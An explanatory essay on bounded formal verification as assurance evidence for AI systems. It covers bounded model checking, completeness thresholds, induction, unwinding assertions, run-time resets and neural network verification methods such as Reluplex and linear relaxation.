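# Sound but Incomplete Bounded Verification as an Assurance Standard for AI Systems

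## What bounded verification is and what it is asked to assure

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers adopted it early because design errors in chips are expensive and simulation can miss them. Engineers have since applied it to software and neural networks. In bounded verification, a restricted form, an analyst sets a limit, such as how many steps the system takes or how far its input may differ from a given example. A program then examines every behaviour within that limit and none outside it.

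The limit exists because the unrestricted question usually takes too much computation to answer. Tripakis (2019), in the university lecture *Formal Verification*, gives the example of a system with 100 yes-or-no variables. It can have 2^100 states, about 10^30, which is far too many for a proof that has to look as many steps ahead as there are states. For neural networks, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact methods quickly become intractable at realistic sizes. Anyone who wants a proof about an AI system will therefore usually get a bounded one, and has to work out how much assurance it gives.

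### Properties, models and solvers

According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), a verification run needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. "Model" here means a mathematical description, not a language model. The property, or specification, is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) separates safety properties, which rule out something bad, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A violation of a safety property is a finite run that ends in the bad state, so a search of limited length may find it.

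In their running example, two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The state is 00 when neither is using it, 10 or 01 when one is, and 11 when both are. From 00 either process may start using the resource, and from 10 or 01 the system returns to 00. The property to verify is that no run starting from 00 reaches 11, and it holds for this system. If a faulty transition from 10 to 11 is added, the run 00, 10, 11 violates the property. A concrete run or input that violates a property is called a counterexample. This one takes two steps, so a search limited to one step would miss it, though its verdict that no one-step run violates the property would be true.

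On real systems, a solver searches for violations. Bounded model checking (BMC) looks for a violation among all executions up to a fixed length. Software translates the model, the property and the length limit into one logical formula whose solutions are exactly the violations within that limit. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be made true, then looks for a solution. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists in the scope searched.

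This procedure does not test whether the analyst wrote down the right property. Biere and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as a 'correct system'", only a system that satisfies its specification or fails to. The proof is also about a model of the system, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

### Three possible verdicts

A verification run ends in "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and "unknown" includes running out of time. The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows how the field weighs these outcomes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. For example, an instance might consist of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image with a permitted amount of distortion, and a number of seconds.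 A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

A verdict of "violated" is easier to trust than a claimed proof, because it comes with a counterexample that anyone can run. The organisers generally do not know the true answer to an instance in advance. When two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation and run the network on the input it supplies. In 2026 that input had to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. If the network's output then met the violation condition only within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not penalise a rival tool that had claimed a proof.

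That middle category exists because networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, while many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers. The network a verifier analyzes may therefore differ slightly from the one that runs, even though both have the same weights. A "holds" result can't be confirmed by running a single input, so confidence in it depends on the verifier's mathematics and code.

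### Proof over a set, and testing by samples

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate a neural network proof with an image of a handwritten 7. Each pixel may change independently by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the property to be proved is that the network's score for "7" stays above its score for every other digit. This property is called local robustness, which means that the decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Standard images of this kind have 784 pixels. Counting only the two extreme values of each pixel gives 2^784 images, or roughly 10^236, so testing a million of them would cover only a tiny fraction.

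A verifier can compute a lower bound on the score for "7" and an upper bound on the score for, say, "1", both valid across the whole region, without running the images one by one. If the lower bound for "7" is above the upper bound for "1", no image in the region scores higher as a 1 than as a 7. The verifier repeats this for the other digits.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds two exceptions, which Dijkstra knew about. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all proves the absence of bugs. If it has infinitely many, the tests still prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. On this view, a test suite is a bounded verification whose scope is a short list of inputs. A solver or a bounding method can cover a region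 of inputs or a family of executions too large to list, but like a test, it proves nothing outside its scope.

Language models are probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a thousand samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A thousand clean samples support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harmful responses is below about 0.3 per cent. They do not show that the rate is zero, and a second thousand may give a different result. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a verifier for language models, criticises sampling because it seldom reaches the improbable tail of the output distribution and because two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

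### Two meanings of "incomplete"

A verifier is sound if, within its stated scope, its verdict "holds" is always true of the model it checked. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one within that scope. A column in Communications of the ACM compares failures of soundness and completeness to a bank's mistakes with card payments. An unsound verifier accepts too much, like a bank that lets fraudulent payments through, and an incomplete one rejects too much, like a bank that declines an honest customer on holiday.

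People who build verifiers and people who build bug finders can use "soundness" and "completeness" for opposite properties. In lecture slides from the University of Athens, Smaragdakis defines an analysis as sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. The two terms switch when the claim changes from "this program is safe" to "this program has a bug", so a sound verifier is a complete bug finder.

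"Sound but incomplete" is similarly ambiguous, and here the ambiguity matters more. BMC stops its analysis at a limit. Tripakis states exactly in what sense this is sound: if the algorithm reports a bad state as reachable, it is reachable, and if it reports "unreachable up to n steps", no path of length n or less reaches one. A complete method would report "unreachable" exactly when no path of any length reaches a bad state. BMC under-approximates, meaning that it covers only some of the real behaviours, so it can miss a violation just past the limit.

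Work on neural networks uses the phrase in a different sense. Wadhwa and colleagues sort network verifiers into sound but incomplete ones, complete ones, and ones with probabilistic guarantees. The incomplete ones over-approximate the network's behaviour. They analyse a set that contains all the real behaviours and possibly some impossible ones, because the larger set has a simpler shape. If the property holds for the larger set, it also holds for the real one. If it fails for the larger set, an impossible behaviour may be the cause, and the verifier is left in what Boumazouza and colleagues call a "don't know" state. Such a verifier can therefore fail to prove a true property, but it will not prove a property that a real behaviour inside the region violates.

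A safety engineer should react very differently to over-approximation and to a step limit that is too short. When over-approximation prevents a proof, the verifier returns "unknown", so the failure is visible, whereas a step limit that is too short can hide a failure because the verifier still reports a clean result. A proof can also be both over-approximate and bounded. The proof about the 7 over-approximates inside its region and does not cover a 7 whose pixels have moved by 0.06.

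Tools for ordinary programs face the problem whenever a program contains a loop. The CPROVER manual explains that a check for bugs within five iterations replaces the loop with five copies of its body. Gadelha's *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction* gives the example of a program that takes an arbitrary whole number, counts it down to zero, and then asserts that it is zero. The assertion is true for every starting value, but five copies of the loop body cover only the values 0 to 5. Gadelha writes that, for soundness, the tool must insert an unwinding assertion, which checks that no execution runs past the chosen loop limit. The tool then reports a failure when the limit is too small. If it instead drops the longer executions, it reports no failure for this program.

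Whether a clean result without the unwinding assertion is sound depends on the claim it is used to support. It is sound up to a limit, as Tripakis describes it, if the claim stays within the bound, but unsound if it is reported as an unbounded result. Judging soundness in this sense therefore requires knowing the claim as well as the tool's reputation for soundness.

### What the limit applies to

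The oldest kind of limit is on the number of steps in an execution. In Biere and colleagues' 2003 survey, bounded model checking typically outperformed the older technique on executions of up to 60 to 80 cycles. Some systems have a completeness threshold, a length at which a bounded check that finds no violation proves the property for executions of every length, but an analyst has to establish the threshold separately.

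Verification of a neural network is usually limited to a region of inputs, such as the region around the 7. The competition's format also allows a union of several boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper value for every input. For ordinary programs, the equivalent limit is a cap on size, such as strings of up to ten characters.

Probability mass is the newest of the three and the least intuitive. For a single prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues explore a language model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and sort them into satisfying, violating and unresolved. Suppose the satisfying responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the violating ones 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unresolved, so the true probability of a satisfying response lies between 0.90 and 0.98. The width of that interval is the unresolved probability. The verdict depends on the assessor's threshold.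 At 0.85 the prompt is safe, at 0.99 it is risky, and at 0.95 it is undecided until the verifier explores further. A prompt can be judged safe even when the verifier has found violating responses, as it has here.

### What gets checked

The simplest thing to verify is a network on its own, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. The difficulty is in specifying the property it should satisfy. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suspect that for some tasks nobody can write one. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the network's answer stay the same for inputs near a given example, so a network can satisfy it even if that answer is wrong.

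The property to verify is often clearer for a controller in its environment, such as the software that steers a vehicle. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" can be stated without mentioning machine learning. The difficulty is instead in modelling the environment. For rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables, and a model that allows every conceivable manoeuvre by other drivers produces so many spurious violations that verification is useless.

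For a language model, the property is usually a deterministic program, anything from a string match to a trained classifier, that is run on the finished response. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to that program. If the classifier fails to recognise a leaked address, the leak is counted as a satisfying response in the proof. For an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools and acts over many turns, verification must also account for the environment.

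The last object is ordinary code, either the software around an AI system (its permission checks, for example) or software that an AI system wrote. According to its quick-start guide, CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, explores all paths through the code on all possible inputs, but the user may have to restrict inputs to some bounded size. In that case, the assurance covers only inputs within that bound. A small program called a harness sets the inputs, assumptions and assertions for each run, so whoever writes the harness decides what the proof covers.

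### The assessor's question

An assessor encounters bounded verification results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor needs to work out which claim in the argument each result supports.

The developers of a hypothetical warehouse robot run a bounded check of 200 steps, each a tenth of a second, and find no violation. They can claim that, in the model, no run of up to 20 seconds from any of the listed starting positions brings the robot within half a metre of a person. They would like to claim that the robot does not come within half a metre of people. To accept that broader claim, the assessor also needs to know several things the check does not establish, namely that the people in the model move as fast as real ones, that the sensors detect what the model assumes they detect, that the robot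 runs the same controller the developers checked, and that the verifier has no bug that matters.

The time limit is the gap that a further proof can sometimes close. If the developers can also prove that every run is back at one of the listed starting positions after exactly 200 steps, the 20-second proof applies again from there, and repeating it covers a shift of any length in the model. Otherwise, the result covers only the first 20 seconds of an eight-hour shift.

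## What theory proves about checking a limited number of steps

A proof about the first 20 seconds of a robot's shift extends to the rest of the shift only under extra conditions. Some are mathematical facts about the system, which an analyst can try to prove. Another is an engineering measure that stops or resets the system before it leaves the range the check covered.

### The formula

A bounded model checker gives its solver one formula. Let s₀ be the state at the start, s₁ the state after one step, and so on up to sₖ, and let p be the property that every state should satisfy. The formula is

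I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ ¬p(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". I(s₀) is true if the system may start in s₀. T(s₀, s₁) is true if the system can move from s₀ to s₁ in a single step. The formula contains one copy of T for each of the k steps, so only a real run of the model can satisfy all of them. The bracket at the end requires the property to fail in at least one state of that run. Any solution is therefore a counterexample, written out state by state.

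Each extra step adds another copy of the system's variables. Checking a system with 100 yes-or-no variables for up to 200 steps takes 20,100 variables, far fewer than the system's 2^100 possible states. The solver may still need exponential time in the worst case.

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, and Clarke, Biere and others gave a longer account in 2001. The earliest model checkers listed reachable states one at a time, which limited them to a few million. Later ones stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs of Boolean functions, and could handle 10^20 states or more. But a BDD can grow exponentially, and its size depends on the order of the variables, which engineers often had to choose by hand. Bounded model checking uses a SAT solver instead, which doesn't have to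 represent the set of reachable states because it only needs to find one solution or show that none exists.

The 1999 paper tested this on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. For the ninth output bit, a BDD-based tool needed more than a gigabyte of memory, while one of the SAT solvers finished in 29 seconds. The paper's circuits were deliberately chosen because they suit BDDs badly, so the industrial comparisons in the 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues are better evidence. On 13 IBM hardware designs with known bugs, the SAT solver Chaff succeeded every time, taking at most six and a half minutes, while IBM's own BDD-based tool got no result on three of them in either of two configurations. The advantage shrank for deeper bugs, although engineers at Compaq reached a bug at cycle 144 in three hours, well past the usual limit of about 80. Most of these experiments measured how quickly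 a tool finds an existing bug, so they provide little evidence about the value of a clean result.

### A counter with eight values

Take a counter x that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 7. The property is that x is never 6. With k = 5, the only possible run is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the formula has no solution and the check is clean. With k = 6, the solver returns the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 as a counterexample. The six clean results at bounds 0 to 5 are all correct, but they don't indicate that the property will fail at step 6.

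If the counter goes up by 2 instead, it takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, then returns to 0. It visits all four values within three steps, and a longer run only repeats them. A clean check with k = 3 therefore proves that x is never 5 in runs of any length.

In both cases the tool reports that it found no violation up to its bound. The cases differ in whether the system can still reach a new state after step k, and the formula contains no information about that.

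### Completeness thresholds and why they are hard to use

A bound of 3 is thus a completeness threshold for the counter that goes up by 2. When every state should satisfy the property, the reachability diameter is always a completeness threshold, because a check with that bound covers every reachable state. The diameter is the number of steps in the shortest route from an initial state to the reachable state that is farthest away. It is 7 for the counter that goes up by 1 and 3 for the counter that goes up by 2.

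It is hard to compute how many steps are enough. To confirm that d steps are enough, an analyst must show that for every run of d + 1 steps there exists a shorter run to the same final state. A SAT solver can only determine whether some solution exists, but this question has the form "for every … there exists". In their 1999 paper, Biere and colleagues expressed it as a quantified Boolean formula, for which they knew of no efficient decision procedure.

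The recurrence diameter can substitute for the diameter. It is the length of the longest run that never visits the same state twice. A SAT solver can find it by searching for longer and longer runs without repeated states until none exists. For runs that begin in an initial state, the recurrence diameter is a safe threshold for the number of steps to check, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. However, it can be far larger than necessary. If an eight-value counter could jump from any value to any other, every value would be one step away and the diameter would be 1. But a run could visit all eight values before repeating one, so the recurrence diameter would be 7. For a 32-bit counter that could jump in the same way, the diameter would still be 1, but the recurrence diameter would be about 4.3 billion.

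Even the exact diameter is often more steps than a solver can check. A 32-bit counter that goes up by 1 needs about 4.3 billion steps to reach its last value, while solvers in 2003 could usually check about 80. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (Reinhard, 2024) notes that both diameters are often exponential in the number of state variables, and that analysts usually have to overestimate them, which makes the bounds larger still. Finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as verifying the system without a bound. In *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*, Cordeiro's flowchart of bounded model checking notes that reaching the threshold "never" happens in practice.

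That is a little too pessimistic, because the bound does reach the threshold for some hardware designs. In the 1999 paper, one of the test circuits rotates the contents of a set of registers by one position per step. With ten registers, a SAT solver established the recurrence diameter in one second and the property in 55, so the result was a full proof. The BDD-based tool exceeded a gigabyte of memory with only seven registers. The 2003 survey also describes work by Baumgartner and colleagues, who analysed the structure of circuits and found that many had diameters as small as 20, but it says it was too early to tell how widely this approach would work. An assessor who is told that a bound exceeds the threshold should ask for the argument, and ask again after a design change, because one added counter can raise the threshold enormously.

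### Proof by induction

k-induction is a way to an unbounded proof that doesn't require a threshold. The base case is an ordinary bounded check that the first k states of every run satisfy the property. For the inductive step, the solver looks for k good states in a row followed by a bad one, and this sequence may begin in any state, including one that the system can never reach. If no such sequence exists, the property always holds. A first bad state would have to come after at least k good ones, and the inductive step has ruled that out.

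For the counter that goes up by 2, with the property that x is never 5, the inductive step fails at k = 1 because 3 is a good value and leads to 5. It fails at k = 2 because of 1, 3, 5, and at k = 3 because of 7, 1, 3, 5. The real counter never takes any of these values, since it starts at 0 and stays even. At k = 4 the sequence would need another good value before 7, but the value before 7 is 5. No such sequence exists, so the step succeeds. The base case only has to check 0, 2, 4 and 6, and together they prove the property for runs of every length. (The 2003 survey numbers the depth of induction from zero, so this proof has depth 3 there.)

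So a failed inductive step is not evidence of a bug. An analyst can often repair the proof by proving a stronger statement. For example, "x is even" holds at the start, adding 2 preserves it, and it implies that x is not 5, so one step of induction is enough. Finding such a statement, called an inductive invariant, is the hard part, and in 2003 analysts typically did it by hand.

Raising k does not always help. Suppose the counter, when at 3, may also stay at 3. The reachable values are still 0, 2, 4 and 6, but the sequence 3, 3, 3, …, 3, 5 now makes the inductive step fail for every k. The survey describes how Sheeran and colleagues fix this by considering only sequences without repeated states. This misses no real violation, because a system that can reach a bad state can reach it without repeating a state. In the example, the proof works again at k = 4. However, the restriction makes the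 formula's size grow with the square of k.

Cordeiro shows how the method works on programs, using the loop that counts an arbitrary whole number x down to zero. For the inductive step, the tool discards the earlier values of x and assumes only that x is above zero. It runs the loop body, assumes that the loop has ended, and checks the assertion that x is zero. A non-negative whole number that is no longer above zero must be zero, so the assertion holds for every starting value.

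Two other methods construct the invariant automatically. Interpolation takes the solver's proof that no violation exists within k steps and extracts a simpler set of states that contains everything reachable in one step and still avoids the violation. The tool repeats this from the enlarged set until the set stops growing. IC3, also called property-directed reachability, uses one-step queries instead of unrolling the system. It finds a state that could lead to a violation, tries to show that the system cannot reach it, and generalises the reason to exclude many similar states. It repeats this until the exclusions form an invariant. Biere and Kröning list both methods alongside k-induction in *SAT Based Model Checking*.

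An invariant has a practical advantage in an assurance case because a second tool can check it without repeating the search. The second tool only needs to confirm that the initial states satisfy the invariant, that every step preserves it, and that it implies the property. None of these methods is guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time on large systems, so a developer may try all of them and still have only the bounded result.

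### Properties that something eventually happens

"The robot eventually returns to its charger" needs different treatment because a finite stretch of a run can't violate it; the robot might still return later. A counterexample has to be an infinite run, which a solver can represent only if the run comes back to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. So the bounded check also requires the last state to have a transition back to a state already visited.

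The 1999 paper uses a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts. The design mistakenly shifts in a 1 each time instead of a 0. When the register holds 111, the next state is also 111, so one state with a transition to itself is the whole counterexample.

For the counter that goes up by 2, the property that x is eventually 5 is false. At k = 3, the solver finds the counterexample 0, 2, 4, 6, which loops back to 0. At k = 2, it finds no counterexample because the run 0, 2, 4 has not closed into a loop, even though x has not reached 5. A clean result for a safety property establishes that nothing bad happens within the bound, but the clean result here does not establish that the good event happens within it.

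A proof requires a separate search for a bound by which every run has reached the event. For "x is eventually 6", that search succeeds at k = 3. Biere and colleagues point out that if this search and the search for a counterexample both continue with rising bounds, one of them must end, since a finite system has either a looping counterexample or a longest run that avoids the event. For linear temporal logic, the standard language for properties of this kind, *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012) cites the result that a completeness threshold always exists. The general bound in the 1999 paper is the number of states multiplied by 2 to the power of the formula's length, which is useless for most real systems. The same paper describes an attempt to prove that a circuit eventually acknowledges every request. Without a usable bound, the attempt could only show that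 there was no counterexample of length 5 or 10.

A safety case can often take a simpler approach and state a deadline. A finite run can violate "the robot returns to its charger within 600 steps", so the ordinary formula applies, provided the bound is long enough to include the deadline.

### Loops and unwinding assertions

An unwinding assertion can turn a bounded check of a program with loops into a full proof. When a tool copies the body of a loop, it puts each copy inside an `if` statement that tests the loop's condition, nested inside the previous one. The unwinding assertion comes after the last copy and checks that the condition is now false. If it passes, every execution has left the loop by then, so the check has covered all of them.

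Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* that their tool, ESBMC, gives an unconditional guarantee for a program when the unwinding assertions pass. Otherwise the guarantee holds only up to the chosen depth. The assertion therefore serves as a completeness threshold for the loop, with the advantage that the analyst can guess a limit and have the tool confirm or reject it. Tools also have an option, which Cordeiro labels unsound, that omits the assertion and continues the analysis as if the loop had finished.

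Fixed loop limits are common in some kinds of code. Wang and colleagues verify an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging encryption keys, whose loops run over exactly 256 coefficients. But checking every iteration can take too long. If a function contains a loop of N iterations and the program calls it K times, the formula the checker must solve contains N × K copies of the loop body. At 256 iterations, the checker ESBMC exceeded a 600-second limit, and the widely used checker CBMC took 599.7 seconds.

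The proposed remedy is a function contract, which states what a function requires, what it guarantees and which variables it may change. The tool verifies the function once against its contract and then uses the guarantee at every call without analyzing the loop again. With N and K both equal to 10, this cut the time from 42.0 seconds to 1.8. But if the tool verified the function only up to some depth, every result that relies on the contract has the same limitation. A contract whose guarantee is too weak can also cause false alarms. The core of the soundness argument was checked in the proof assistant Lean, but the tool's C++ code was only tested.

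### Thresholds for the size of the input

A program that accepts arrays of any length has infinitely many possible states, and in general both diameters are infinite too. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs, 2023) therefore defines a threshold as a set of input values. If the program is correct for every value in the set, it is correct for every possible input value.

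A loop that reads neighbouring elements of an array shows why such sets can be small. Suppose the array has s elements, numbered from 0 to s − 1, and the loop reads element i + 1 for every i from 0 to s − 2. The last element it reads is number s − 1, which exists at every length that lets the loop run. If the loop instead ran to i = s − 1, it would read element s, one past the end, at every such length. The length cancels out when the last index read is compared with the last index in the array, so checking one length at which the loop runs covers them all. In a bubble-sort example with particular constants, the paper shows that checking arrays of length 2 is enough.

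Fixing the size of one input can also free computing time. In their hypothetical example, a tool has time to check a program's array and list up to size 10 each. If the analyst fixes the array at length 2, the tool might check lists up to size 15 in similar time. The overall guarantee remains bounded because the tool still checks lists only up to a limited size.

The results cover only memory safety, meaning that the program never accesses memory it should not. They don't show that the array ends up sorted. Reinhard covers simple programs that step through arrays without allocating or freeing memory, and leaves automation and other data structures to future work. Outside these patterns, developers justify small bounds by the intuition that bugs tend to show up on small inputs. Reinhard and colleagues warn that proofs using such bounds without formal backing "can easily convey a false sense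 of correctness".

### Enforcing the bound at run time

An unwinding assertion cannot pass on a loop that is meant to run forever, such as a controller's main loop. Developers who also have no threshold or invariant can still change the system so that it never runs past the bound.

Suppose a bounded check has shown that no run of up to k steps from any state in a set C violates the property. If some mechanism always returns the system to a state in C within k steps, the property holds for as long as the system operates. At any moment, at most k steps have passed since the system was last in C, so the check covered the run it has followed since then. If the mechanism instead stops the system for good within k steps, the whole operation is a single run that the original check covers.

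The counter that goes up by 1 violates its property at step 6. If a timer resets it to 0 after every fifth step, it counts from 0 to 5 repeatedly and never reaches 6. Resetting it after the sixth step is too late to prevent the violation.

The mathematics is easy, and most of the effort goes into showing that the assumptions hold for the real system. The reset must return both the system and its environment to a state that the check started from. Rebooting the warehouse robot's controller in the middle of an aisle resets the software but not the robot's position or the people around it. The developers must either bring the robot back to a listed starting position within the 200 steps or repeat the check from a much larger set of positions. Similarly, clearing a software agent's conversation does not recall an email it sent or restore a file it deleted. Properties that accumulate across runs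 are especially easy to get wrong. If an agent may spend up to £40 in each run and must never spend more than £100 in total, every run can pass its check and the third can still break the total limit, because the reset doesn't return the money.

Stopping also takes time, and the stopped state has to be safe. If braking takes 10 of the robot's steps and the check covers 200, the watchdog must act by step 190, and the model must include the braking. A person can still walk to within half a metre of a stopped robot, and an aircraft in flight may have no safe stopped state.

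The mechanism must also count the same steps as the check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines this problem in agent harnesses, the software that runs a language model in a loop and decides when a task is finished. In its design, a failed task can send work back to an earlier task for repair, and the earlier task then gets its attempts back. If each task has its own repair allowance, two tasks can send work back to each other forever without either counter running out. With one global allowance of R repairs, the total number of attempts is at most R + 1 times the sum of the tasks' attempt limits. Five tasks with three attempts each and two repairs can therefore use at most 45 attempts. The harness also enforces its spending limit during each attempt, because a check between attempts would come too late to stop one that overspends.

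When Bhardwaj and colleagues audited their own work, they found six cases of a declared bound that nothing enforced, including one that a proposition in their paper assumed. They are independent researchers writing about their own system, so the number doesn't show how common the fault is elsewhere. But it gives an assessor reason to ask for a test in which the system tries to run past its limit. Their proofs cover only whether the agent's work ends and whether an independent check has approved each task. Bounded verification has to check whether the agent behaves safely before it reaches the limit.

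Finally, no physical mechanism is perfectly reliable. If the robot resets every 20 seconds, it does so 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift and 360,000 times in 250 shifts. If each reset independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one missed reset over those 250 shifts is about 30 per cent. A missed reset takes the robot into states that the check didn't cover, though it doesn't necessarily cause an accident. The claim in the assurance case therefore has to include a failure rate for the reset, even though the bounded check is a proof.

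## What theory proves about approximating a neural network

A feed-forward neural network has no loops, so every input passes through a fixed number of layers. A formula that contains each layer once therefore covers every run completely, and there is no need to find a completeness threshold. A step limit is needed again when a controller calls the network repeatedly or a language model takes its own output as further input. Ordinary programs are difficult to verify because the path to a bad state may be long, whereas the difficulty with networks, according to Sälzer and Lange (2022) in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, is that even one input can take infinitely many values. The limits of a proof about a network are therefore the region of inputs it covers, how coarsely the verifier approximates the network in that region, and how long the verifier may run.

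### Exact encodings

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(x, 0), where x is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer plus a constant. When x is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs x. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Each ReLU's state can change with the input. If the states were known and fixed, the network would be a linear function, and finding its largest output over a box of inputs would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

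Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

where x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property that y is at most 0.6. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states. If both are inactive, x is at most 0 and y is 0. If only the first is active, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y equals x. If both are active, x is above 0.5 and y is exactly 0.5. The fourth combination would need x to be both below 0 and above 0.5, which is impossible. The largest possible y is therefore 0.5, and the property holds.

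A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a SAT solver with a solver for arithmetic, can do this case analysis automatically. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied such a solver to prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 cases (about 2 × 10^90). The solver represents the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to be inconsistent during the search. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only where repairs don't resolve the inconsistency. Many ReLUs never need a split, and the solver proved several properties of these networks.

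Another exact method is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For the first ReLU in the example, let a be the output, s the part that the ReLU cuts off, and z a switch that is 0 or 1. In the encoding that Sälzer and Lange describe, the constraints are x = a − s, a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, a ≤ 1 − z and s ≤ z. If z is 0, s must be 0 and a equals x, so the ReLU is active. If z is 1, a must be 0. The 1 in the last two constraints is the largest absolute value x can have, so the encoding needs a bound on every neuron's input, which in general requires a bounded input region.

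A SAT solver alone can verify binarised networks, whose weights and internal values are all +1 or −1. For example, if a neuron has five inputs and no added constant, it outputs +1 when at least three inputs match the signs of their weights. A Boolean formula can express that condition exactly, so the solver can treat the network like a circuit, provided the network's inputs are also Boolean.

### How hard the exact question is

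*Reluplex* also proved that deciding exactly whether any input in the region violates the property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

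Sälzer and Lange accepted the conclusion but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a violating input and ran the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and writing one down might take too many digits. The repair is to guess the state of every ReLU instead and solve the resulting linear program, which has a short solution if it has any. To show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, the original proof builds a network that encodes a Boolean formula. For "at least one of these three is true" it uses 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which outputs 1 if one of the inputs is 1, but also if all three are 1/3 and none is true. The network therefore has to exclude fractional inputs, and Sälzer and Lange corrected how it does this.

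The problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values. But Sälzer and Lange also show that it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. The problem is hard because of the ReLUs that can be either active or inactive in the chosen region.

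NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. It also helps explain why the two verdicts differ so much as evidence. Every violation has a counterexample short enough to check quickly, but unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some true properties have no short proof in any system.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger result, that for some families of networks every complete verifier must take exponential time. As worded, this would appear to prove that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, which nobody has proved. An assessor should read the result as assuming this.

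### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Verifiers for larger networks usually start with bounds that take less computation than an exact answer. The simplest method, interval analysis, takes the least computation and tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron might take. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, the second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.5. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0.5 in the second. Interval analysis doesn't rule this out because it ignores the fact that both ReLUs receive the same x.

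Errors of this kind grow with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some intermediate bounds in a tighter method with intervals to split the work between two graphics processors. On digit classifiers from the 2022 verification competition, the lower bounds on the outputs moved by up to 5.64 for a network described as 256×4 and by up to 792 for the deeper 256×6 network. The bounds were still sound, but one that is off by 792 is unlikely to prove anything useful.

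Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU's input x can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The relaxation allows any output a that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These lines enclose a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. For the first ReLU in the example, the upper line is a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second ReLU's output, b, so only the lower lines for b, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5, affect the upper bound on y. Solving the linear program shows that a − b is largest at x = 0.5, where a can be 0.75 and b can be 0. The upper bound on y falls from 1 to 0.75.

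The mixed-integer encoding produces the same triangle if the switch z can take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the constraints a ≤ 1 − z and s ≤ z gives a + s ≤ 1, and substituting s = a − x gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The relaxation therefore drops only the exact problem's requirement that each ReLU be either active or inactive.

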